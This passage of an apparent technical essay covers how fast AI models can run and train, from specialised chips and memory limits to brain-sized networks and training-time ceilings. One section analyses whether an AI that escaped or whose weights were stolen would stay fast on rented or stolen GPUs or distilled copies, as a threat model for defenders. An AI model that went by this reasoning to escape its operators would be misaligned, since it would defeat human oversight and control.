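Taalas compares the HC1 with an NVIDIA H200, which runs the same model at about 230 tokens per second, and the HC1 is 74 times as fast. This is a weak baseline, since the speculative decoding system described earlier reached 858 tokens per second on H100s with a model of the same size. The HC1 is about 20 times as fast as that system. Taalas also tested the HC1 on short texts, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The chip uses only three or six bits for each weight, which Bajic acknowledges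 makes the answers somewhat worse than on a GPU.

Larger models are harder to build this way. At the HC1's density, a trillion weights would fill about 125 chips, and passing data between them would again cause delays. Taalas planned a medium-sized reasoning model for spring 2026 and a leading large model, on denser second-generation chips, for the winter. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026).

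### Why words per second is a poor measure of thought

People speak about 2.5 words per second and read about four. The table converts the measured speeds from tokens to words, at three quarters of a word per token.

| Model and size | Machine | Precision of the weights | Date (2026) | Tokens per second | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | 3 and 6 bits | February | about 17,000 | about 13,000 |
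| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | not stated | August | over 4,400 | over 3,300 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | not stated | August | 3,431 | about 2,600 |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | Cerebras CS-3 | 4 bits | May | 981 | about 740 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, size undisclosed | Cerebras CS-3 | same as standard service | August | up to 750 | about 560 |

GPT-5.6 Sol can write about 140 times as fast as a person reads, and the HC1 could write a 100,000-word novel in eight seconds. Llama 3.1 8B writes 17 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, but it does not think 17 times as fast in any useful sense, because it does about a quarter of the arithmetic for each token and cannot solve many of the problems that Kimi K2.6 can. People also do much of their thinking without putting it into words, so their speaking rate is a poor measure of how fast they think.

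Even capable models differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 42 million tokens on a suite of tests where the median model used 62 million. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model's successor gets better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. Halving the number of tokens a model needs shortens its reasoning time as much as doubling the speed at which it generates them.

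Whole tasks also speed up less than writing does. Cerebras compared the fast and standard versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on legal, financial and engineering tasks, and the fast version finished 5.6 times sooner. On difficult exam questions, where the model spends most of its time writing, it finished 6.9 times sooner. If writing became 14 times faster and nothing else changed, Amdahl's formula implies that other steps, such as running programs and waiting for their results, took about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks and 8% on the exam questions. Even infinitely fast writing would then make the professional tasks only about nine times faster. The true shares may be smaller, because 14 is the highest speedup OpenAI advertised and the average was probably lower.

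Faster tools, or tasks that need fewer tools, would raise this limit. OpenAI expects the new mode to let researchers run several rounds of experiments in one working day instead of a single batch overnight. That would be a large gain, but each round would still take at least as long as its experiments.

### What the speed costs

The largest drawback is limited memory. Twenty wafers hold 880 gigabytes in total, which is less than the memory of four Rubin GPUs. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs at least 20 wafers for texts of a million tokens and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They estimate that the hardware would cost more than $20 million and require a megawatt of power before the model could write its first token. They therefore expect customers such as OpenAI to limit the length of the text that a model can use on these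 machines. An AI that thinks very fast but can keep only a short record of its own reasoning would be at a disadvantage on long projects.

Prices per token are less extreme, because many users share the wafers. A Cerebras manager told VentureBeat that the company's prices are in the middle to upper part of the range for GPU services. Capacity is a tighter constraint than price. Cerebras did not open Kimi K2.6 to the public, partly because a single user could take over the whole cluster, and running it left no room for several other large models. OpenAI also charges extra for speed on its more widely available services. *GPT-6 Astra* lists output at $50 per million tokens, or $100 in Fast mode, a less extreme option than Ultrafast. At the Fast mode price, a model that wrote 750 tokens per second continuously would cost about $6,500 a day.

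Claims about power are harder to compare. A CS-4 rack with three wafers draws around 130 kilowatts. That is roughly half the draw of comparable AMD and NVIDIA racks, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Cerebras advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. But Xie and colleagues find that the new wafer does twice the work for almost twice the power, so it is only slightly more efficient at best. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from running models differently, for example by giving some of the work to other chips. Taalas says the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of conventional hardware and costs a twentieth as much to build.

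The owner of a Taalas chip also can't change the model it runs. Groq and Cerebras machines can load new weights at any time. On the HC1, the operator can add only low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the output of the fixed ones. These can teach a model a style or a narrow skill, but they cannot replace it with a better one. Bajic says that Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into a chip. An AI that improved its own weights every week would produce about eight versions in the time it took to make a chip of the first. It could still use hardwired copies of an older version for routine work, while the newest version ran more slowly on ordinary chips.

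### Four ways to get more memory and less delay

Ma and Patterson propose research in four areas that might bring future chips closer to the speed of SRAM without limiting them to so little memory. The first is high-bandwidth flash, which is stacked like HBM but uses the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for HBM, and deliver the same 1,638 gigabytes per second. Flash wears out if a computer writes to it too often, so it suits a model's weights, which do not change while the model is running, but not the record of the text, which the computer keeps adding to.

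A chip with eight such stacks could hold all of Kimi K2.6 with plenty of room left. Reading the 16 gigabytes of weights needed for each token would take 1.2 milliseconds, which would allow up to about 800 tokens per second without any messages between chips. The speed would be lower in practice because each read from flash takes microseconds to begin, and the chip cannot start fetching a layer's experts until the model has chosen them.

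The second proposal is to place small processors close to the memory but on separate chips. Putting them on the memory chips themselves would save more energy, but programmers would have to divide the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely exchange data. With separate chips, each piece can be about a thousand times larger. Ma and Patterson expect this design to provide two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt.

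The third proposal is to stack processor and memory vertically, with thousands of short connections between them. The simplest version puts the processor in the bottom layer of an existing HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power for moving data by a factor of two to three. A custom design could also raise the bandwidth. Such a stack is difficult to cool, but a language model serving only a few users needs little arithmetic, so designers could run the processor at a low clock rate.

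The last proposal is to improve the links between chips. Networks with more direct connections need fewer hops, and switches can add up partial results on the way. Ma and Patterson also suggest that when a message arrives late, a chip might continue with an old or made-up value, if this doesn't noticeably worsen the answers. Calculations by Davies and colleagues suggest that improving the links may matter most for a single copy.

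### Would a fast AI slow down if it left its machines?

An AI that depends on a few hundred unusual machines for its speed might seem easier to contain. If thieves stole its weights, or if it escaped to other computers, the copy would lose that speed, and one could argue that it would be too slow to be dangerous.

Kimi K2.6 runs at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras, about 146 on the best GPU service and 43 on the median one, which suggests how much speed an escaped copy would lose. The model could also run on a server with no AI chips. By Ma and Patterson's figures, twelve modules of ordinary memory hold 768 gigabytes and deliver about 610 gigabytes per second, enough for at most 38 tokens per second. That is still more than ten times as fast as a person speaks. The escaped copy would be slow only compared with copies still on the Cerebras wafers, which could do in one day the reasoning that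 would take it 23 days on the median GPU service. Defenders with access to the wafers would have an advantage, at least on problems that depend on serial speed.

Ordinary hardware is also getting faster. In August 2026, Xie and colleagues put the theoretical ceiling for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin, at 200 tokens per second for one user of a leading model. But TileRT had already reached up to 500 with a large model on chips of that generation. On 1 October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-6 Astra on Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times its standard speed. The announcement gives no figure in tokens per second, so the service may still be slower than the Cerebras one. OpenAI's engineers used the company's own models to improve the GPU software. An AI that can write such software itself would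 depend less on specialised chips.

Another reply is that an AI could move to weaker hardware by making itself smaller. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, which has 671 billion parameters. R1 solved about 80% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73% and one with 8 billion solved 50%. With four-bit weights, the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, and a single H100 could run it at up to about 200 tokens per second. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, though very slowly according to heise online.

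Competition problems have short, checkable answers, and distilled models may lose more on long projects or on tasks that need wide knowledge. The drop from 80% to 50% is already large for an AI that has to get many steps right in a row. But an escaped AI would not have to use the smallest computer it could find, because GPUs it could rent or steal are common enough for it to keep most of its ability while running at tens to hundreds of tokens per second. Without rare hardware, its serial speed would be perhaps 5 to 25 times slower, which would give defenders some time, but the AI could still be dangerous.

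## Whether a brain-sized network could run faster than a brain

Kimi K2.6, the model that ran at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras's wafers, has a trillion weights. A human brain has roughly 200 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which play a role similar to weights. In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell argues that an AI as generally capable as a person would need a network about as large as the brain. He concludes that such a network would think no faster than a person if it ran on GPUs, and that buying more GPUs would allow more copies to run but wouldn't speed them up.

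### Why a thousand GPUs would give a thousand copies

Cannell begins his case for a brain-sized network with how much a mind has to remember. He divides human experience into steps of about 200 milliseconds, roughly the time of one glance or one word. An older person has lived through about 10 billion of these steps, and a glance contains about 100,000 bits after compression, for a total of about 10¹⁵ bits. Two hundred trillion synapses storing five bits each would also hold about 10¹⁵ bits, and Cannell thinks this match is probably not a coincidence. He adds that primates, whales and elephants each evolved large brains independently, along with lifespans of 40 years or more.

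Arithmetic is not the obstacle to running a brain-sized network. A synapse receives a signal about once every two seconds on average, and Cannell counts each signal as one to ten multiplications. By this count, the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, about as many as a single GPU of the early 2020s could do with low-precision numbers.

Memory is a much bigger problem. The 10¹⁵ bits take up 125 terabytes, and a GPU of that period had less than a thousandth of this, so just storing the network would take more than a thousand GPUs. Cannell says these GPUs could run about a thousand copies of it at the speed of a brain, but could not run one copy a thousand times faster.

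The time it takes to read the weights limits how fast the network can run. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory. If about 1,560 H100s hold the network and read all of it for every update, the network can update at most 42 times per second. A Rubin GPU reads its memory in 15 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 67 updates per second. In a brain, according to Cannell, a group of neurons takes about 10 milliseconds to combine a few signals and pass on the result, so the brain can do about 100 steps per second. The GPUs' arithmetic units would be idle most of the time, as in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, and the operator could use them to run more copies with the same weights. GPUs of 2022 could do about a thousand operations in the time they took to fetch one byte, so the number of copies is also about a thousand.

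Running a single copy would also waste a lot of energy. Cannell estimates that moving a bit across the 3 centimetres between a GPU and its memory takes about 3 picojoules, which agrees with Ma and Patterson's figure for HBM. At that rate, reading all the network's weights once takes 3,000 joules, and doing so 100 times per second draws 300 kilowatts, not counting the arithmetic. A brain runs on about 10 watts. Its weights are stored in the synapses where they are used, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights. When a thousand copies share each reading of the weights, Cannell's estimate falls to a kilowatt or less per copy.

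An operator could try to speed up one copy by spreading the network over many more GPUs, so that each reads less of it. In a discussion of his essay, Cannell rejected this idea, saying that a million GPUs would give a million copies, not a thousandfold speedup. His claim is too strong as a general rule, because in Erdil's simple formula the 70-billion-parameter model runs almost ten times faster on 26 chips than on one. But Erdil also found that a dense model's maximum speed falls with the square root of its size. For 100 trillion parameters, his rule gives about six forward passes per second on H100s, close to the five per second implied by Cannell's 200-millisecond steps. Erdil's estimate does not depend on Cannell's assumptions about the brain, so it gives some independent support to the conclusion that a dense network of this size would run at roughly human speed on these GPUs.

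Cannell argues that the brain already uses close to the minimum number of sequential steps, so a cleverer network could not think much faster by using fewer. People can recognise a complex scene in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps. He takes vision as representative because the same kind of brain tissue handles many other tasks. This assumption is weak, since animals have depended on vision for hundreds of millions of years and nobody did AI research until recently. Cannell concedes that the brain looks quite inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

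### Chips that calculate where they store

Cannell makes an exception for neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain. Rager and Webster describe in-memory computing as a key feature of these chips. The chip does its calculations where it stores the weights, which avoids the von Neumann bottleneck.

One way to build such a chip is with a grid of wires called a crossbar. The horizontal wires carry the inputs as voltages, and a device at each crossing stores one weight as its electrical conductance. The current through each device equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and each vertical wire adds up the currents from the devices along it. The grid therefore multiplies a matrix by a column of numbers in one step, without moving any weights.

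Heat would be the main limit on the speed of such a machine. Cannell estimates that an electronic equivalent of the brain would draw about 10 watts if it ran at 1,000 cycles per second, the top firing rate of neurons. At a million cycles per second, it would draw about 10 kilowatts and give off about as much heat per unit of surface area as a GPU. At a billion, it would draw 10 megawatts, and a machine the size of a brain would become much hotter than the surface of the sun.

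These figures also count against Cannell's argument, because dedicated circuits could run a brain-sized network vastly faster for someone willing to pay. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would draw ten kilowatts, less than a tenth of what a single Cerebras CS-4 rack draws. Large data centres already supply more than 10 megawatts, although engineers would have to spread the circuit out to cool it, and the longer wires would use more energy. Cannell largely accepts this. In the same discussion, he imagined a neuromorphic machine that runs a thousand different minds at 100 times human speed, for the price of a GPU system that runs a thousand copies of one mind at human speed. He expects such machines to arrive after the first AGI, which he thinks will run on GPUs.

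Cannell calculates that analogue multiplication with eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 electrons or other charge carriers, so designers can't shrink analogue devices very far without losing precision. Copying a trained network out of an analogue chip would also be harder than copying a file, because training adapts the weights to the quirks of that chip.

Some digital chips already have part of the advantage. A Cerebras wafer can read its whole memory over 10,000 times faster than an H100 can read its own, but storing 10¹⁵ bits would take about 2,800 wafers. Taalas's HC1 comes closer to the brain's layout, but its weights are fixed, so it could not learn as a brain does. At its density, 200 trillion weights would take 25,000 chips. If Cerebras demonstrates the speed it claims for models with more than 50 trillion parameters (a quarter of the brain's synapse count), Cannell's limit will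 apply to GPUs but not to all the hardware AI companies can buy.

Cannell also claims that the brain uses almost as little energy as physics allows for a computer of its kind. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes this, but Cannell's argument about GPUs does not depend on that claim.

### Counting signals instead of operations

A program could save time by reading only the weights of active synapses. If a synapse receives a signal every two seconds, it has a 0.5% chance of receiving one in any given 10-millisecond step, so the program could skip almost all of the weights. But the weights it needs would be scattered across memory, and GPUs are slow at reading scattered data.

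Supercomputer operators measure this ability in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links, or edges, that a machine follows each second in a huge random network of points. In the benchmark, the machine starts at one point, follows every link from it, then every link from the points it has reached, and so on. The score therefore depends far more on memory and communication than on arithmetic.

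AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) estimates how many traversed edges per second (TEPS) a brain would score if each signal through a synapse counted as one edge. The research group multiplies 180 to 320 trillion synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The table compares this range with the scores of machines on the Graph500 list, which ranks computers by TEPS. The score for the H100 cluster comes from NVIDIA.

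| System | Date | Trillion TEPS |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia (US) | November 2014 | 24 |
| Frontier (US) | June 2025 | 30 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | June 2025 | 204 |
| Cluster of 8,192 H100 GPUs (US) | November 2025 | 410 |
| Human brain | estimate | 18 to 640 |

Frontier scores about three times as high as Fugaku on the HPL arithmetic benchmark, but only a seventh as high on Graph500. How machines rank therefore depends heavily on whether one counts arithmetic operations or signals.

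The H100 cluster followed about 50 billion links per second on each GPU. At that rate, matching a brain would take between 360 and 12,800 GPUs, compared with one GPU when estimated from arithmetic operations. Cannell's estimate of about a thousand GPUs is within this range. If this rate were the only limit, the cluster could run a brain-like network at between 0.6 and 23 times the speed of a brain.

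The comparison is rough. AI Impacts ignores communication inside neurons and assumes that following a link does the same job as a neuron's signal. Points in the benchmark have 32 links on average, far fewer than the thousands of connections a neuron has. But the benchmark's random links are probably harder for a computer to handle than the brain's connections, many of which are short. The score also measures throughput, and serial speed could be lower. To run at 23 times the speed of a brain, the cluster would have to finish each 10-millisecond step in 0.43 milliseconds, which leaves time for only about 14 all-reduces of 30 microseconds each.

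### What brain simulations have achieved

Neuroscientists have directly measured how fast computers can run large networks of simulated neurons. The last column of the table shows how many seconds each machine took to simulate one second of brain activity.

| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network (2013) | K computer, 82,944 processors | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | about 2,400 |
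| Cortical microcircuit (2022) | One server with 128 cores | 77,000 | 300 million | 0.67 |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | about 32 |

The K computer in Japan was one of the world's fastest machines in 2013. Researchers from Japan and Germany filled its memory with a network that had about 5% as many synapses as a human brain, and the computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of the network's activity.

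In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth and colleagues (2022) simulated the neurons beneath about one square millimetre of the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. On one server, each second of brain activity took 0.67 seconds to simulate, so the simulation ran faster than the real tissue. Adding a second server cut the time to 0.53 seconds, which means doubling the hardware raised the speed by only about a quarter.

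That one server did about a tenth as much work per second as the entire K computer, measured as the number of synapses times the simulated time, divided by the running time. Nine years of progress in chips and software explain some of this, and the K computer team wanted to run the largest possible network, not the fastest. The small network also fitted on one server, so messages did not have to cross a large machine. Fast simulations have so far been small, as in molecular dynamics.

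The mouse cortex simulation shows how much the level of detail affects speed. Fugaku is about 40 times faster than the K computer at arithmetic and simulated a network with 400 times fewer synapses, yet it took 32 seconds to simulate one second. Each neuron in the mouse simulation had many connected parts, each with its own voltage, while each neuron in the two earlier simulations was a single point that added up its inputs.

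The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, identifies memory and communication between processors as major hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains. It also stresses that researchers lack much of the biological data needed to make a simulation behave like a particular brain. Faster computers would not supply that data.

However, an AI does not have to copy biology in such detail. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) by comparing two ways to multiply numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes thousands of times longer.

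Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to reproduce its behaviour exactly at full speed, although less exact programs had already run the same games well on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Another program simulates old games transistor by transistor, and in 2011 even the fastest computers could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed this way. The slowness of the brain simulations may likewise reflect the computation needed to imitate neurons more than the computation needed to think.

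### How large does the network have to be?

Byrnes rejects Cannell's claim that a human-level AI needs a brain-sized network. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming computer from January 2023, with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AGI at human speed. For this estimate, the AI must be able to do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He also assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have spent a few years making it efficient.

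Byrnes's estimate of the brain's arithmetic is similar to Cannell's, at no more than about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The graphics card can do 8.3 × 10¹³. But he estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, over 10,000 times less than Cannell's 125 terabytes. He reasoned that at least a tenth of the cortex holds knowledge of the kind a language model also has, such as vocabulary and facts, and that this knowledge compresses to about 10¹⁰ bits. Ten gigabytes would also be enough to store 100 bits every second for 25 years, which he thought was, if anything, too much.

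The card can read 10 gigabytes about 100 times per second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough for human-speed thought, partly because people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment. For example, a person may not connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing. This would not happen if the brain searched its whole memory for every thought.

Byrnes says a brain has 100 trillion synapses but stores so little partly because each patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately, while an artificial network can use the same weights for the whole image. Another reason is that synapses do calculations as well as store information, so a fact that the brain uses in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses.

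Byrnes reports that Cannell read a draft and raised two objections: that compressing the memory might greatly increase the arithmetic needed, and that a person is unlikely to store less than a language model while being more capable. Byrnes replied that people's advantage was in working out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which does not depend on storing more knowledge. He also estimated that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about a tenth as much arithmetic per "thought" as the part of the brain that does similar work, so its compact storage did not seem to require extra calculation. This comparison is very loose because it treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thought.

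In 2024 Byrnes made two corrections but kept his original probabilities. He raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is more than the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, but one Rubin GPU could hold it. He also recognised that a network may need much more capacity to learn than to store what it has learned, because learning requires keeping track of many possible ideas before it is clear which are right.

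If Byrnes is right, a brain-like AI could run much faster than a person on current hardware. A Rubin GPU has about 19 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090. If memory bandwidth sets the AI's speed and an RTX 4090 is just fast enough to run it at human speed, one Rubin GPU could run it at about 19 times human speed. Splitting the AI across several chips would increase the speed further.

An AI might also need a smaller network than a brain because it can specialise. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who pointed out in 2018 that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. Byrnes estimates that such a network needs fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought a mind no more complex than a crow's could conceivably outperform people at science if its designers built it for that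 purpose.

Language models now provide a better test than chess of whether an AI needs a brain-sized network. Cannell inferred from GPT-3 and its predecessors that matching people on benchmarks would take slightly more than 100 trillion parameters. Kimi K2.6 has a hundredth as many and stores them in 4 trillion bits, or 0.4% of Cannell's figure for the brain. Yet it can write software and solve hard technical problems at hundreds of words per second. Much expert work therefore does not seem to require a network as large as the brain.

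The claim is more plausible for learning. Cannell notes that GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words, while a person encounters perhaps 10 billion in a lifetime. He estimated that a language model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance. A larger network might learn more from each example. Byrnes's second correction also suggests that learning a skill may require a large network even when using it does not, and the success of distillation is consistent with this. An AI could therefore do most of its thinking in a small, fast network and still need a large, slow one to learn new skills.

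### Would copies at human speed be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, objected to Cannell's emphasis on energy, saying that it makes up less than 10% of the cost of computing, so AI companies could buy more. Cannell's own estimates are close to this figure. He put power and cooling for each copy at about $2,000 a year, and the total cost of renting professional GPUs at about $20,000. Cannell replied that on GPUs the extra energy would go into moving weights, not into faster thought. Kokotajlo's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that energy would make AGI too expensive than against Cannell's limit on speed.

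Kokotajlo also doubted that the limit on speed would protect anyone. He agreed that on current hardware, anyone who can run one AGI can easily run many. If Cannell is right about the price, a thousand copies would cost about $20 million a year. Each could work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, so even a copy that thinks at human speed would finish a long project sooner than a person.

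Another participant calculated that the world's electricity supply would limit such AIs to the equivalent of about a billion human brains, and thought an intelligence explosion would then stop at roughly the ability of human civilisation, though with much better coordination. Kokotajlo thought this greatly understated what the AIs could do. He pointed out that the staff of SpaceX use about as much energy as the same number of high-school students but can build rockets. He expected humans to lose control long before the AIs reached a billion brain equivalents.

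The size of the network may matter more for detection. Kokotajlo found it plausible that energy companies would notice an AGI that needed a supercomputer, so some government would at least know that the project existed. But if Byrnes is right, an AGI could run on a computer in someone's home. He cites an estimate that NVIDIA had sold 130,000 RTX 4090 cards by the time he wrote, apparently mostly to people with gaming computers.

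## How quickly a new model can be trained

Davidson and colleagues estimate that developers need about three months to train a new leading model. An AI that improves itself by training successors would have to wait that long in each round, unless extra chips could shorten the training run.

Training starts with random weights and improves them in a long series of small updates. For each update, the model reads a batch of text and predicts every next token. The software compares the predictions with the real text, then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the error. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust all the weights, and the next update starts from the adjusted weights.

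Chips can process all the tokens in a batch at the same time, because the text already exists. This makes training much easier than writing to divide among chips. But the updates have to happen in order, since a gradient is accurate only near the weights for which the chips calculated it. Within each update, the data must also pass through the layers in order, first forwards and then backwards. This gives:

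minimum training time = number of updates × shortest time per update

### How large a batch is worth using

A developer can reduce the number of updates by using a larger batch for each. The gradient from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the best direction, so doubling the batch allows a better step and roughly halves the number of updates. Once the estimate is good, more text improves it very little, just as a pollster who has already asked 10,000 people learns little from asking 10,000 more. The point where the benefit starts to run out is called the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, define it with a formula that fits their training runs well. For a batch of *B* tokens and a critical batch size of *C*:

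tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + *B*/*C*)

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + *C*/*B*)

At the critical batch size, a training run needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of tokens. A batch ten times larger cuts the number of updates by 45% but requires 5.5 times as many tokens.

In their tests, the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and did not depend on model size. Another team had found almost the same growth rate in 2024 with a different training method. If this holds for larger runs, training on a hundred times as many tokens would take only about ten times as many updates.

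Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during a training run in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved copies of two models from different stages of training, continued each with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not make training worse. This size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with a small batch and doubling it twice, they trained a one-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer updates, with slightly better results. They say it is unclear whether the levelling off fits the square-root rule.

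The limit also depends on the optimizer. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) compares AdamW, the usual optimizer, with two newer ones that treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every weight separately. AdamW got worse as the batch grew beyond NVIDIA's normal 25 million tokens, but the newer optimizers worked well up to 100 million. In one test, the team trained a sparse model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. Tripling the batch to 75 million tokens cut updates from about 120,000 to about 40,000. The model's score on a difficult knowledge test fell from 58.2 to 55.6, still above the 54.5 that AdamW achieved with the smaller batch. Sparse models may tolerate large batches better than dense ones because each expert receives only a small share of the tokens.

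Better optimizers can therefore reduce the number of sequential updates, and researchers are still finding them. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that, in a test on a very small model, quadrupling the batch size cut the time needed to match AdamW from 25 minutes to 8, assuming enough chips to keep the time per update constant.

### What a hundred times more chips would change

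Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters needs at least 20 trillion training tokens, and the critical batch size is 100 million tokens. Training then takes at least 200,000 updates. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, and an H100 running at 40% of its peak does about 400 trillion operations per second. The table assumes that chips stay at 40% of peak however many are used.

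| H100s | Batch (tokens) | Updates | Tokens read | Time per update | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25 million | 1,000,000 | 25 trillion | 7.5 s | 87 days |
| 500,000 | 2.5 billion | 208,000 | 520 trillion | 7.5 s | 18 days |
| 500,000 | 100 million | 400,000 | 40 trillion | 0.3 s | 33 hours |
| 500,000 | 25 million | 1,000,000 | 25 trillion | 0.075 s | 21 hours |

If the developer enlarges the batch a hundredfold, each chip does as much work per update as before, so communication between chips is no harder. But the run is only about five times faster and wastes most of its arithmetic. If the developer keeps the original batch, each chip would get only 50 tokens' worth of work per update and would probably spend much of its time waiting for the others, even though this option looks best in the table.

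*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives a formula for the largest group of chips that can stay efficient. For this model, the formula puts the limit at somewhat more than 100,000 H100s with a batch of 25 million tokens, and roughly 500,000 with a batch of 100 million. The 33-hour run, some 60 times faster than the original, is therefore about the best that 500,000 chips could do. By contrast, a single copy of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example generated text fastest on about 26 chips.

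Some companies already have enough chips for runs this short. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 runs as large as GPT-4's each month, or one every 31 hours. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train the original. But developers have mostly used extra chips to train larger models, and their runs have become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

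The chain of updates itself would allow a much shorter run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a matrix multiplication and the messages that go with it take at least 9 microseconds, however small the chip's share of the work. In their simplified model, each layer needs two multiplications forwards and two backwards:

shortest time per update = 4 × layers × 9 microseconds

With 100 layers, each update would take 3.6 milliseconds, so 400,000 updates would take 24 minutes. At the efficiency assumed above, reaching that speed would require about 40 million H100s, far more than any company has.

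### A forecast of the largest possible run

Larger models need more updates and more arithmetic per update. To train one in the same time, a developer has to use more chips, so each chip handles a smaller part of every matrix multiplication. Halving a chip's matrices in every dimension halves its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte of data moved. Beyond a certain model size, the chips therefore finish their arithmetic before the next data arrives.

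Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated where this happens in a three-month run. They simulated every way of dividing the work and set the limit where efficiency falls below 80% of what a single chip can achieve. For dense models on H100s, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in total (FLOP). Such a run would need about 2.6 million H100s even if they all worked at peak speed. A developer could still train a larger model in three months, but would need disproportionately more chips.

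Latency sets a second limit, which extra chips cannot overcome. At 3.6 milliseconds per update, about 2.2 billion updates fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per update, the batch size that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume, a model could be trained on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 440 trillion parameters, about twice the number of synapses in a human brain. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. No larger dense model could finish training in three months.

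Both limits depend heavily on the assumptions, as the results for the first one show.

| Assumption for a three-month run of a dense model | Size at which efficiency drops (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary links | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Links as fast between servers as inside them | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Ordinary H100s, but batch sizes grow faster | 3 × 10³³ |

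The last figure is above the original latency limit because larger batches raise that limit too. The first four rows assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of total computation, and the last assumes roughly the cube root. The square-root rule of Bergsma and colleagues falls between the two, at about the fourth root, if model size and training text grow in proportion. NVIDIA's tests used batches of 25 to 100 million tokens, well above 4 million. In the simplified formula, the limits rise with the square of the batch size, so a batch of 25 million would make them about 40 times higher than a batch of 4 million would. The central forecast of 2 × 10²⁸ therefore now looks too low, although its assumption that chips never fail is too optimistic.

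The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, is well below either limit. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the computation used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, runs would reach the lower limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a little over two years after Grok 4, and the higher limit of 2 × 10³¹ in less than seven. Companies may already have done larger runs without disclosing them. Money could also become the limit first. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

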